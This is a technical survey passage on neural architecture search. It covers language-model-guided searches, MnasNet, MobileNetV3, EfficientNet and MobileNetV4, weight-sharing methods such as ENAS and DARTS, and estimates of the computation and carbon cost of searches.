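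The four reported ImageNet networks range from 77.67% accuracy with 289 million multiply-adds to 80.03% with 610 million. The figures for competing methods come from their original papers, which used different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method. Even on those figures, the smallest network isn't clearly better than NSGANetV2, a 2020 evolutionary method that reached 77.4% with 225 million multiply-adds.

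### Language models as a source of mutations

Random mutation does not use what people already know about neural networks. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to propose or apply changes to an architecture, because these models are trained on much of the field's literature and can write the code for a new layer.

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with no architecture and no fixed search space. One language-model agent proposes a design or a change, another writes the code, and a short training run scores the result. Unlike aging evolution, which discards old networks, the system keeps every network in a family tree. To choose which network to extend, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child whose family has the highest value, until it reaches a network with room for another child. A family's value is the average score of a fixed fraction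 of its members, taken from the top. One lucky score therefore counts for less as the family grows, and failed experiments don't count against a promising family.

The resulting test errors were 2.05% on CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on CIFAR-100, lower than for any of the searches Yu and colleagues compared. However, CIFAR-10 leaves little room for improvement. AmoebaNet-B, another relative of AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 2.13% in 2018, which amounts to eight more misclassified test images.

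Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, gave the language model a smaller role. Their program, LLMasTool, collects about 1,400 modules from four public code libraries and represents a network as a tree of them. An algorithm chooses the kind of edit, such as swapping or inserting a module, and favours kinds that have raised accuracy before. The language model, Qwen3-8B, only fills in the remaining details.

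LLMasTool was compared with searches of NAS-Bench-201, a fixed space of 15,625 cells, using the same training procedure and size limit. On CIFAR-100, with 500 architectures each, aging evolution reached 71.8% accuracy in that space, REINFORCE 71.7% and random search 71.0%. The best cell in the space reaches 73.5%, so no search strategy could have done better there. LLMasTool averaged 76.5% over three runs of 100 architectures each, and reached 77.8% with 500.

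Most of LLMasTool's advantage came from parts other than the language model's own ideas. Yoshimura and colleagues tested variants on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with one epoch of training per network:

| Variant | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Starting network | 24.2% |
| Language model rewrites the code freely | 28.6% |
| Language model chooses edits to the tree | 33.4% |
| Full system, but with only basic modules | 33.2% |
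| Full system | 40.8% |

Accuracy rose with added instructions that left the language model few decisions, and it fell sharply without the human-designed library modules. Training for only one epoch favours networks that learn fast. Qwen3-8B is also a small model, and a stronger one might lose less accuracy when it writes the code itself.

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) divides the search between a language model and aging evolution. The language model, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, first tries up to 160 designs. It then turns the best one into a search space by marking up to 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. Aging evolution searches the combinations of modules with a population of 16 and at most 160 more training runs.

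AgentNAS, a system by Jeong and colleagues, beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which include images, audio and heart recordings. On CIFAR-100, the language model's own design had an error of 16.7%, and evolution lowered it to 15.5%. But when Jeong and colleagues repeated six of the tasks with ten random seeds, evolution gave a significant improvement on only three.

They also replaced evolution with random search in the same spaces, and each method did better on three of the six tasks. The choice of space made a much bigger difference than the search method. On a task built from tiles of CIFAR-10 images, random search over 160 networks in the language model's space had an error of 11.3%, while random search over 1,000 networks in einspace, a much broader space from 2024, had an error of 69.1%.

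### Architectures that a search space contains but sampling misses

Einspace defines networks with a grammar. Sampling a network starts with a single symbol for the whole network and repeatedly replaces symbols with smaller parts until only basic operations remain. The grammar covers several families of networks, including convolutional ones, so Einspace's poor result on images seems odd.

In *IBUS*, Artykbayev, Rapp and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason when they examined 2,000 random architectures produced by this top-down sampling. Skip connections and convolutions were rare, even though the grammar allows both. For example, a pattern that needs four particular replacements in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance, appears about once in 10,000 attempts. An evolutionary search that starts from such samples has few good parts to copy, and must build the missing ones through a series of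 mutations that may not help until the last is in place.

IBUS builds networks from the bottom up, starting with a pool of basic operations. It joins some of them into a block in a randomly chosen way, checks that the block is valid, and adds it to the pool as material for larger blocks. Samples made this way contain far more skip connections and convolutions. Artykbayev and colleagues got higher mean accuracy with IBUS than with einspace on all seven of their tasks, by up to 13.7 percentage points, using the same evolutionary settings. IBUS also changes the search space, so better sampling may not account for the whole gain.

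## Searching for small, fast models: MnasNet, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet

The phone-sized NASNet-A and the hand-designed MobileNet do almost the same amount of arithmetic per image, at 564 and 575 million multiply-adds. But on a Google Pixel phone, NASNet-A took 183 milliseconds per image and MobileNet took 113. The NASNet search had scored candidates only on accuracy, and adding a penalty for arithmetic would not have accounted for this difference in speed. *MnasNet* (2018), the Google paper that reports these timings, added measured speed to the score. The networks that followed from it, including MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, brought searched architectures into everyday use.

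### MnasNet's reward

The time a network takes to process one image is its latency. MnasNet used the same kind of controller as NASNet, but rewarded it for each candidate as follows:

reward = accuracy × (latency / target)^w

The exponent w is negative, so a slower network scores lower at the same accuracy. The Google team chose its value using the rule of thumb that doubling the latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 73.5%. They wanted the slower, more accurate network to score the same as the faster one, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, or w ≈ −0.07.

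Here are three invented candidates with a target of 80 ms:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Latency | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 80 ms | 0.75 × 1 = 0.750 |
| B | 76% | 100 ms | 0.76 × 1.25^(−0.07) ≈ 0.748 |
| C | 74% | 60 ms | 0.74 × 0.75^(−0.07) ≈ 0.755 |

B's extra point of accuracy doesn't quite make up for its extra 20 ms. B would need about 76.2% accuracy to tie with A. C scores highest because the reward keeps rising as latency falls below the target.

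With a single exponent, the latency target doesn't affect the ranking. Changing it from 80 to 40 ms multiplies every reward by the same number, so the balance between speed and accuracy depends only on the exponent w. Finding a network with a particular speed may therefore require several searches with different exponents. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) introduced TuNAS, a search whose reward controls the final latency precisely and needs much less of this tuning.

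The MnasNet team also tried a nearly hard latency limit, with an exponent of 0 up to the target and −1 above it. Candidate B would then score 0.76 × 0.8 = 0.608. Because of this penalty, the controller concentrated on faster networks. The softer reward produced candidates from under 40 ms to over 110 ms, so the team could pick several good networks from one search.

### A search space made of blocks

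NASNet repeats the same cell throughout the network. This is wasteful on a phone because early layers work on much larger grids than late ones, so an operation that takes little time near the end may take a lot near the start. MnasNet's search space instead divides the network into blocks and makes separate choices for each:

- the type of convolution, which can be ordinary, depthwise (one filter per channel) or an inverted bottleneck;
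- the filter size, 3×3 or 5×5;
- whether to include squeeze-and-excitation, a small add-on that rescales each channel by a factor computed from all the channels' averages;
- the skip operation, which can be a plain skip connection, pooling or nothing;
- the number of filters and layers, each equal to, a little above or a little below the number in MobileNetV2.

The inverted bottleneck comes from MobileNetV2, a hand-designed Google network. A 1×1 convolution first increases the number of channels, a depthwise convolution then filters each channel separately, and another 1×1 convolution reduces their number again. A skip connection joins the two narrow ends when they have the same size.

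All layers within a block share one design, which keeps the search space manageable. With 432 options per block and five blocks of three layers, there are about 10¹³ possible networks. Choosing a design separately for each of the 15 layers would give about 10³⁹.

The MnasNet team scored about 8,000 candidates by training each for five epochs on ImageNet and timing it on a Pixel 1. They then trained the 15 best in full. They searched on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10 because a network found on CIFAR-10 usually has to be enlarged for ImageNet, which changes its latency.

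| Network | Architecture | Multiply-adds | Latency on Pixel 1 | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV2 | hand-designed | 300M | 75 ms | 72.0% |
| MobileNetV2, 1.4 times as wide | hand-designed | 585M | 143 ms | 74.7% |
| NASNet-A, phone size | searched | 564M | 183 ms | 74.0% |
| AmoebaNet-A, phone size | searched | 555M | 190 ms | 74.5% |
| MnasNet-A1 | searched | 312M | 78 ms | 75.2% |

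The new reward alone did not produce this result. When the team used it with NASNet's cells, the search found a network with 72.0% accuracy at 100 ms, which is faster than NASNet-A but slower than MobileNetV2, which has the same accuracy. Using the reward with the block-based space gave 75.2% at 78 ms. Part of the gain came from squeeze-and-excitation, which MobileNetV2 lacks. Without that option, the search found a network with 74.5% accuracy at 77 ms.

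Mixing layer types also helped. Networks built from a single layer type were either less accurate than MnasNet-A1 or much slower. The most accurate of them reached 75.6% but took 146 ms.

### MobileNetV3: search, trimming and hand editing

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes two networks, Large and Small, which both needed substantial work after the search. For Large, the Google team started from MnasNet-A1 because the same controller and search space gave similar results. For Small, they ran a new search with w = −0.15 because accuracy changes more steeply with latency in very small networks. With this exponent, a doubling of latency is worth about 11% more accuracy (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11).

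The next step was NetAdapt, an automatic trimming method from Yang, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *NetAdapt*. The MobileNetV3 version works like this:

1. Generate several variants of the current network, each faster by at least 1% of the starting network's latency. A variant has either a narrower expanded layer or narrower bottlenecks in all the blocks that share a bottleneck size.
2. Keep the trained weights that still fit, train each variant for another 10,000 steps, and measure its accuracy.
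3. Choose the variant that loses the least accuracy per millisecond saved.
4. Repeat until the network reaches the target latency, then train it from scratch.

Researchers then changed parts of the network that the search could not alter. They moved a large 1×1 convolution near the end to after the final pooling, where it processes one position instead of a 7×7 grid, and removed the layers this made unnecessary. These changes saved 7 ms. Reducing the first layer from 32 filters to 16 saved another 2 ms with no loss of accuracy.

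MobileNetV3 also changes the function that many layers apply to their outputs. Swish improves accuracy but includes an exponential that is slow to compute on a phone, so MobileNetV3 approximates it with h-swish(x) = x · min(max(x + 3, 0), 6) / 6, which needs only simple arithmetic. In MobileNetV3-Large, h-swish raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.2% and added about 1 ms of latency.

| Part of MobileNetV3 | Origin |
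| --- | --- |
| Block layout of Large | earlier search (MnasNet-A1) |
| Block layout of Small | new search with w = −0.15 |
| Final widths inside the blocks | automatic trimming with NetAdapt |
| Smaller first layer and shorter last stage | people |
| h-swish, and which layers use it | people |
| Fixed size for squeeze-and-excitation | people |

MobileNetV3-Large has the same 75.2% accuracy as MnasNet-A1 but takes 51 ms on a Pixel 1, compared with 71 ms for MnasNet-A1 in the same test. The 20 ms reduction came entirely from changes made after the original search, including about 9 ms from the two hand edits to the first and last layers. MobileNetV3-Small has 67.4% accuracy and takes 15.8 ms, compared with 64.9% and 20.3 ms for a small MnasNet.

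### EfficientNet: search once, then scale by rule

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used search to design only the smallest network in a family. They took MnasNet's search space and replaced latency in the reward with the number of multiply-adds, because they weren't designing for a particular device. The exponent was again −0.07, and the target was 400 million multiply-adds. The resulting network, EfficientNet-B0, resembles MnasNet but is slightly bigger.

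The larger members, B1 to B7, came from a scaling rule. A network can grow in depth (more layers), width (more channels) or resolution (larger input images), and each helps less and less when used alone. Compound scaling increases all three together, with one number, φ, controlling the size:

depth × α^φ, width × β^φ, resolution × γ^φ, where α · β² · γ² ≈ 2

Width and resolution appear squared because doubling either one quadruples the arithmetic, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Doubling the width doubles both the number of filters and the number of channels each filter takes in. Doubling the resolution doubles the size of the grid in both directions.

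Tan and Le set φ = 1 and ran a small grid search around B0, which gave α = 1.2, β = 1.1 and γ = 1.15. One scaling step therefore means 20% more layers, 10% more channels and 15% more pixels along each side. It multiplies the computation by

1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² = 1.2 × 1.21 × 1.3225 ≈ 1.92

B7 needs about 95 times as much computation as B0, which corresponds to seven such steps (1.92⁷ ≈ 96).

To test the rule, Tan and Le enlarged B0 to about 1.8 billion multiply-adds in four ways. Adding only depth gave 79.0% accuracy, only width 78.9% and only resolution 79.1%, while compound scaling gave 81.1%. The advantage was smaller for ResNet-50, where compound scaling reached 78.8% and depth alone 78.1% at about the same computation. The constants came from a grid search on one small network, so there's no particular reason to expect them to be best for other networks or much larger sizes. Tan and Le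 say that searching for the constants on a large model could give better results but would take far more computation.

The published figures from 2019 were:

| Network | Weights | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3M | 0.39B | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 26M | 4.1B | 76.0% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19M | 4.2B | 82.9% |
| NASNet-A, largest | 89M | 24B | 82.7% |
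| EfficientNet-B7 | 66M | 37B | 84.3% |
| GPipe | 557M | not listed | 84.3% |

B7 matched GPipe's accuracy, the best of the time, with less than an eighth as many weights. Tan and Le also sent their predictions for ImageNet's private test images to the organisers, and B7 scored 84.3% there too, so the result isn't an artefact of choosing networks on the public validation images.

However, the table does not isolate the effect of the architecture. Tan and Le credit the gains to the architecture, scaling and better training settings together, and the older networks' figures come from older training methods. When Tan and Le later trained ResNet-50 with newer settings and more epochs, it reached 78.1%, one percentage point above B0's original figure.

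### EfficientNetV2: searching for training speed

EfficientNet needs little arithmetic for its accuracy, but the larger versions were slow to train. Tan and Le (2021) found in *EfficientNetV2* that large input images fill the memory of a graphics processor or TPU (Google's AI chip), so each training step can process only a few. Depthwise convolutions also slowed training because, although they need few multiply-adds, they often leave much of the chip idle.

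In an experiment on B4, Tan and Le replaced the inverted bottlenecks in the early stages with a version that uses one ordinary 3×3 convolution in place of the first two steps. The arithmetic rose from 4.5 to 7.5 billion operations, yet training sped up from 262 to 362 images per second on each TPU core. Making the same replacement in every stage slowed training to 254 images per second and lowered accuracy. Since the best mixture wasn't obvious, they left it to a search with this reward:

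accuracy × (training step time)^(−0.07) × (number of weights)^(−0.05)

The search sampled up to 1,000 candidates and trained each for about 10 epochs. Tan and Le had reduced the search space by dropping options that the earlier search never used and keeping its channel counts. They considered the reduced space small enough to make random search a workable alternative to reinforcement learning.

EfficientNetV2-M trained in 13 hours on 32 TPU cores, while B7 took 139 hours to reach similar accuracy. Some of this elevenfold speedup comes from a new training method that starts with small images and gradually enlarges them. B7 took 54 hours with the same method. The training method therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.6, and the new network for a factor of about 4.

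Tan and Le also changed the scaling rule. They found that enlarging every stage equally was not the best use of computation, so they added more layers to the later stages and capped the image size at 480 pixels.

### MobileNetV4: one network for many chips

A search that rewards speed on one phone's processor can produce a network that is fast only on that kind of processor. Qin, Leichner and colleagues (2024) report in *MobileNetV4* that MobileNetV3 runs well on ordinary phone processors (CPUs) but less well on phones' graphics processors, signal processors and AI accelerators.

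They explain this with a simple model in which each layer takes as long as the slower of two tasks, doing its arithmetic and moving its data. Suppose a layer does 10 million multiply-adds on 1 million bytes of data, or 10 per byte. On a chip that can do 5 multiply-adds in the time it takes to move a byte, the arithmetic takes longer, so cutting multiply-adds makes the layer faster. On a chip that can do 100 in that time, moving the data takes longer, so cutting multiply-adds doesn't make the layer faster. CPUs tend to be closer to the first case and accelerators to the second.

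The MobileNetV4 search used TuNAS, in which candidates share the weights of a supernet. Qin and colleagues restricted the space to parts whose speeds rise and fall together across devices, and then optimised mainly for latency on one accelerator, Google's Edge TPU. The targets were:

- 0.2 ms and 285 million multiply-adds for the small network;
- 0.6 ms for the medium one;
- 2.3 ms on the Pixel 6's chip and 2.0 ms on the Pixel 7's for the large one.

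Each size had its own search, so there was no fixed scaling rule as in EfficientNet.

Sharing weights biased the search towards small layers. To reduce this bias, Qin and colleagues split the search into two stages, first choosing the number of filters and then the arrangement of depthwise convolutions. Compared with a single-stage search, the two-stage search raised accuracy from 81.26% to 81.48% and cut latency from 3.85 to 3.67 ms.

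On a Pixel 6 CPU, the small MobileNetV4 reached 73.8% accuracy in 2.4 ms, while a half-width MobileNetV3-Large reached 69.2% in the same time. The MobileNetV4 models were at or near the best available trade-off between speed and accuracy on most of the devices tested. Qin and colleagues retrained the older MobileNets with modern settings to make the comparison fairer. This raised the accuracy of the original 2017 MobileNet from 70.6% to 74.0%, but that of MobileNetV3 only from 75.2% to 75.5%. MobileNetV3's lead shrank from 4.6 points to 1.5, though MobileNetV3 remained much faster on a CPU.

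### Use in 2025 and 2026

Most people who use these networks today download one already trained on ImageNet instead of running a search. They then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on their own images. MobileNetV4 is available in timm, a popular open-source library of image models, and in Google's TensorFlow Model Garden. Its large version was also part of MLPerf Mobile 4.0, an industry speed test for phones. *A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) is a typical example of how researchers use EfficientNet. It loads B0's weights from timm and fine-tunes them for 11 medical image tasks.

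EfficientNet's continued use is easiest to see in medical imaging. *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) includes it among six widely used networks for grading diabetic eye disease, and *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) includes EfficientNet-B0 among seven networks for pneumonia. *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025) uses B4 to outline collapsed lungs. These papers show that researchers use EfficientNet, but not how many hospitals do. According to *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework with EfficientNetV2-M* (2025), chest X-ray researchers still largely use older, hand-designed networks, namely DenseNets and ResNets.

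Elsewhere, vision transformers and large pretrained models have taken over much of this role. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to update each patch with information from all the others. *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026), a study of wastewater microscopy, compared eight pretrained models, none of them an EfficientNet. Two were vision transformers and six were ConvNeXts, hand-designed convolutional networks that borrow ideas from transformers. Five of the eight had learned from unlabelled images by a method called DINOv3. In *Easy Peeler* (2026), transformers gave the best results on eight of ten medical datasets, although the task was to align pairs of scans, not to classify them.

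Whether convolutional networks or transformers do better seems to depend on the amount of data. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reviews earlier comparisons and finds that fine-tuned convolutional networks still do better than compact transformers on small medical datasets, while transformers do better where data are plentiful. The usual explanation is that convolutions have a built-in, useful assumption that nearby pixels are related, which transformers have to learn.

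### A controlled test on microscope images

Many such comparisons mix up the effects of architecture and pretraining. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (Graemer and Di Caprio, 2026) separated the two using LIVECell, a large public set of microscope images. Fiore and colleagues (2025) had reported a large advantage for convolutional networks on the same dataset, but they had not matched the networks' pretraining.

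Graemer and Di Caprio trained two EfficientNets and four vision transformers to identify the type of a single cell. They matched the training procedures, kept cells from the same original image out of both training and test sets, and ran everything three times. For one network of each kind, they also compared pretrained weights with random ones:

| Network | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy with pretraining |
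| --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 87.8% | 90.5% |

B5 and ViT-B/16 differ by only 0.2 points when both start from random weights and by less than one point when both are pretrained. A pretrained B5, however, beats a ViT-B/16 trained from random weights by 3.6 points, so pretraining mattered more than the choice between these two networks. The best transformer, ViT-S/8, which uses smaller patches, reached 91.3% and was practically tied with B5. Pretraining also mattered more than size, since a pretrained B0 with 4 million weights reached 90.0% and beat a B5 with 28 million weights that was trained from random weights.

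Three runs on one dataset can't show that the two kinds of network are equally good, and Graemer and Di Caprio don't claim that. Images of single cells also contain little background, so attention across the whole picture may help less with them than with ordinary photographs.

The most accurate small network in the study was a B0 trained by distillation, in which a network learns to match the outputs of other networks as well as the correct labels. With three B5s as teachers, B0 reached 92.4%, higher than any individual network in the comparison, with no change to its architecture or the computation needed to run it.

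The speed measurements also show that multiply-adds, which EfficientNet's original reward counted, can be a poor guide to speed. On an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, B0 classified about 5,960 images per second. ViT-S/16, a transformer that needs 11 times as many multiply-adds per image, classified about 7,380.

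## What a search costs and how the cost was cut

Early searches took thousands of GPU-days because they trained every candidate separately. In 2018, DARTS and ENAS (Efficient Neural Architecture Search), the latter by Hieu Pham and colleagues, cut this to a few days or less on a single GPU. Some current methods train no candidates. *DIFFNAS* (2026), for example, generates architectures with a diffusion model and scores them without training them.

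| Search | What it trained | Hardware and time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First controller search (2016) | 12,800 networks, 50 epochs each | 800 K40 GPUs, 28 days | 22,400 GPU-days |
| NASNet | 20,000 networks, 20 epochs each | 500 P100 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 GPU-days |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 networks, 25 epochs each | 450 K40 GPUs, about 7 days | 3,150 GPU-days |
| MnasNet | about 8,000 networks, 5 epochs each | 64 TPU v2 devices, 4.5 days | 288 TPU-days |
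| ENAS | one supernet | one GTX 1080 Ti, under 16 hours | under 0.7 GPU-days |
| DARTS | one supernet | GTX 1080 Ti | 1.5 or 4 GPU-days, depending on the version |
| *DIFFNAS*, in a space of 15,625 cells | no candidates | 0.004 GPU-hours | 0.0002 GPU-days |

These totals leave out the training of the final network.

### Checking the totals

Real and colleagues ran 450 GPUs for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days (75,600 GPU-hours). Each of the 20,000 networks took about 3.8 GPU-hours on average, or nine minutes per epoch. The long final training of the 20 enlarged networks added about 9% to the search's computation, since an epoch of an enlarged network takes roughly 3.6 times as much arithmetic as an epoch of a network trained during the search.

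The figure of 3,150 GPU-days covers only one search. The comparison of evolution, reinforcement learning and random search took 15 searches, or about 47,000 GPU-days, not counting the tuning runs.

The total for the 2016 search is less certain. Zoph and Le report training 800 networks at once on 800 GPUs. The 28-day duration comes from the later NASNet paper, and *AutoML* (2019), a survey, gives the same number. Another survey, *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* (2023), gives two weeks, which would halve the total to 11,200 GPU-days. If the search took 28 days, each of the 12,800 networks took an average of 42 GPU-hours, and each epoch took over five times as long as it did for AmoebaNet's candidates on the same model of GPU. The 2016 networks used ordinary convolutions, which need more arithmetic, but the 28 days may also cover more than one of the three searches that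 Zoph and Le ran.

In a footnote to the NASNet paper, Zoph and colleagues give the totals for the earlier search and their own as 22,400 and 2,000 "GPU-hours", but these are GPU-days, equal to 537,600 and 48,000 GPU-hours. They also call the newer search about seven times as efficient, which matches the ratio of calendar days (28 to 4), but the ratio of GPU-days is 11.2. Their appendix mentions 450 GPUs instead of 500, which would lower NASNet's total to 1,800 GPU-days.

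The totals are hard to compare because the searches used different processors. NASNet's total is lower than AmoebaNet's partly because a P100 is faster than a K40, and partly because NASNet's candidates were smaller and trained for five fewer epochs. Converting between processors by their published peak speeds is unreliable. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists a peak speed for the TPU v2 that is 2.4 times that of the P100, but the TPU ran a translation model 4.3 times as fast.

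Not every early search was this large. MetaQNN, another reinforcement-learning method, used 10 GPUs for 10 days, according to *AutoML*.

### Energy and carbon

The best-known estimate of a search's emissions is for a text model, not an image classifier. In 2019, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer, a translation network, emitted 284 tonnes of CO₂e (carbon dioxide plus the equivalent amount of other greenhouse gases). Patterson and colleagues recalculated the figure using the hardware and data centre Google actually used, and got 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Three members of Patterson's team had built the Evolved Transformer, so they knew what had been run but also had a stake in the result.

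Their calculation is easy to follow:

- 200 TPU v2 chips ran for 6.8 days, which is 32,640 chip-hours.
- Each chip drew 208 watts on average, including its share of memory, network and host computer. That makes about 6,790 kWh.
- Cooling and other overheads added 10%, for a total of about 7,470 kWh.
- The local electricity produced 0.431 kg of CO₂e per kWh, which gives 3.2 tonnes.

The biggest error in the earlier estimate was Strubell and her colleagues' assumption that the search had trained full-size translation models. It had trained small ones as a proxy and enlarged only the winners. According to Patterson and colleagues, this error made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high even for an organisation with average equipment.

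The remaining factor of about 4.7 comes from Google's equipment. The 2019 estimate assumed P100 GPUs in an average US data centre, which uses 1.58 kWh for every kWh that reaches the computers. Google's data centre used 1.10, which explains a factor of 1.4, and its more efficient processors account for the other factor of about 3.3. Emissions from Google's electricity were 0.431 kg per kWh, almost exactly the US average, so they did not contribute to the difference.

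The popular press also mistakenly reported the search's emissions as those of training a single model. Training one medium-sized Evolved Transformer on TPUs took about 30 kWh, and the search used 250 times as much. Researchers run the search once for a given type of problem and search space, then reuse the result in the models they train.

A search saves energy overall only if its result is used enough. The older Transformer needed 40 kWh to reach the same accuracy, so each training run with the new architecture saves about 10 kWh, and about 750 runs save the 7,500 kWh that the search used. Training a very large model can save that much in one run. Google used the Evolved Transformer for its chatbot Meena, whose training emitted 96 tonnes. Patterson and colleagues estimate that this choice saved 48.5 tonnes, 15 times the emissions of the search. Their estimate implies that the older architecture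 would have needed 50% more energy. With the 33% difference that they measured on translation, the saving would be about 32 tonnes, still ten times the emissions of the search.

Running a model often uses more energy than training it. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that 80–90% of machine-learning computation goes into serving finished models. If training takes 10 units of energy and serving takes 90, a method that doubles the training energy but cuts the serving energy by 20% lowers the total from 100 to 92. This is the strongest argument for searches like MnasNet's, which look for a network that takes less computation to run as well as being more accurate.

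The same formula gives a rough figure for AmoebaNet. Suppose each K40 drew 271 watts, as Patterson and colleagues measured for the newer P100, and the data centre was like the one above. One search would then have used about 23 MWh and emitted just under 10 tonnes, roughly as much as eight passengers' return flights between San Francisco and New York. The 2016 search would have emitted nearly 70 tonnes if it lasted 28 days. Since the power draw and the type of data centre are assumed, only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

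*Primer* (2021), another search for a text model, used 1,146 TPU v2-days. Scaling from the corrected Evolved Transformer figure gave 2.06 tonnes.

### ENAS: one set of weights for all candidates

The AmoebaNet search trained each candidate for 3.8 GPU-hours, kept its accuracy and threw the weights away. ENAS keeps the weights. Its candidates are all parts of one supernet, so two candidates with the same operation in the same place also use the same weights there. The search works like this:

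1. The controller samples a candidate. ENAS trains it on one batch of images, which changes only the weights that the candidate uses. It repeats this with new candidates for one pass through the training data.
2. ENAS freezes the weights. The controller samples more candidates, measures each on a batch of validation images and learns from the results by REINFORCE.
3. The two phases alternate until the search ends.
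4. The controller samples several final candidates. ENAS keeps the one with the highest validation score and trains it from scratch.

When candidates share weights, a new one starts with weights that earlier candidates have trained, and scoring it takes one batch of images instead of hours of training. On CIFAR-10, the network found this way had an error of 2.89% with cutout, compared with 2.65% for a NASNet-A with 3.3 million weights. The NASNet search took about 3,000 times as many GPU-days.

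ENAS scores each candidate using weights that are a compromise between all the candidates, rather than weights trained for it alone. These shared weights suit some candidates better than others. Roshtkhari, Toews and Pedersoli (2026), in *Debiased One-shot NAS via Density-aware Sampling*, explain one cause. Training one candidate also improves others that would change the weights in similar ways, so an unusual candidate benefits little. It may score badly because the shared weights have hardly been trained for it, even if it would do well with its own.

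In *HEP-NAS*, Li, Zhang and colleagues point to co-adaptation, in which weights come to depend on each other and distort the accuracy estimate. "Few-shot" methods, including theirs, reduce this problem by splitting the supernet into several smaller ones so that fewer candidates share each set of weights, but the extra supernets require more training.

Another remedy is to train the shortlisted networks separately. In *Low-Rank Weight Sharing for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), the search starts with 2,000 architectures and trains its supernet for 80 epochs in each of four rounds. It then trains the five best candidates separately for 50 epochs and picks one. This corrects the order within the shortlist, but it can't recover a good network that the supernet ranked too low to make the shortlist.

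### DARTS: turning the choice into a mixture

DARTS also uses a supernet but has no controller. In a normal cell, each connection applies one operation. During a DARTS search it applies all of them and adds up the results, with a weight for each. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, give the formula. If α(o) is the score of operation o on a connection, its share of the mixture is the softmax

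share(o) = exp(α(o)) / Σ exp(α(o′)),

where the sum runs over all the operations.

Suppose a separable convolution has a score of 1.0, a skip connection 0.8 and max pooling 0.1. Their shares are then 45%, 37% and 18%. Replacing a choice between operations with shares that can change by tiny amounts is called continuous relaxation. It gives the validation loss a gradient with respect to the scores, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust the scores.

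The search has five steps:

1. Start with nearly equal scores, so that every operation has about the same share.
2. On a batch of validation images, adjust the scores to lower the validation loss.
3. On a batch of training images, adjust the weights to lower the training loss.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the search ends.
5. Keep the operation with the highest score on each connection (the argmax) and the two strongest inputs of each intermediate state. Stack the resulting cells into a larger network and train it from scratch.

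Step 2 needs a shortcut because solving the two-level problem exactly would take a complete training run for each adjustment. DARTS replaces that run with a single training step, and its faster version skips even that step.

The toy problem from the DARTS paper illustrates the difference. Its training loss is (w − A)², its validation loss is Aw − 2A + 1, and the correct answer is A = 1. Without looking ahead, the search treats w as fixed, so the slope of the validation loss with respect to A is w − 2. Training pulls w towards A. The process settles at A = w = 2, where the validation loss is 1, although it would be 0 at A = w = 1.

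If the search now looks one training step ahead, with a step size of 0.5, w moves to w − 0.5 · 2(w − A) = A. Substituting this into the validation loss gives (A − 1)², which leads to the correct answer. One step is enough here because the training loss is a parabola. In a real network, one step moves the weights only a small part of the way to their trained values.

On CIFAR-10, the version that looks ahead took 4 GPU-days and found a network with 2.76% error. The faster version took 1.5 GPU-days and reached 3.00% error. These search times exclude about one GPU-day for choosing between the results of repeated runs and 1.5 GPU-days for training the final network. Shukla and colleagues, who favour solving the two-level problem more exactly, find that methods of this kind generally beat sampling-based ones in both accuracy and efficiency.

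DARTS never scores an individual architecture on its own during the search. In the example above, the final argmax keeps the convolution and removes operations that supplied 55% of the mixture. The remaining weights were trained alongside those operations, and the search doesn't measure how well the cell works without them. The supernet is also shallower than the final network, because holding every operation in memory at once leaves less room for layers. PC-DARTS addresses the memory problem, and P-DARTS adds cells gradually during the search. DARTS can also fill its cells with skip connections. Pang and colleagues argue more generally that scoring networks early in training favours ones that are easier to attack.

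### Once-for-All: many networks from one training run

ENAS and DARTS train the chosen network again from scratch, so a designer who needs networks for ten kinds of phone must do this ten times. *Once-for-All* (2019), by Han Cai and colleagues at MIT, trains one supernet well enough that its subnetworks can be used without retraining.

The supernet has five units. Each can have two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible filter sizes and three possible widths. A layer therefore has nine settings, and the number of networks is

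(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ = 7,371⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹.

Training randomly chosen networks of all sizes from the start works poorly because they interfere with each other. Cai and colleagues use progressive shrinking instead. They first train the largest network, then also allow smaller filters, then fewer layers, and finally fewer channels. The smaller networks start from the most useful weights of the larger ones and learn to match the largest network's outputs, as in distillation.

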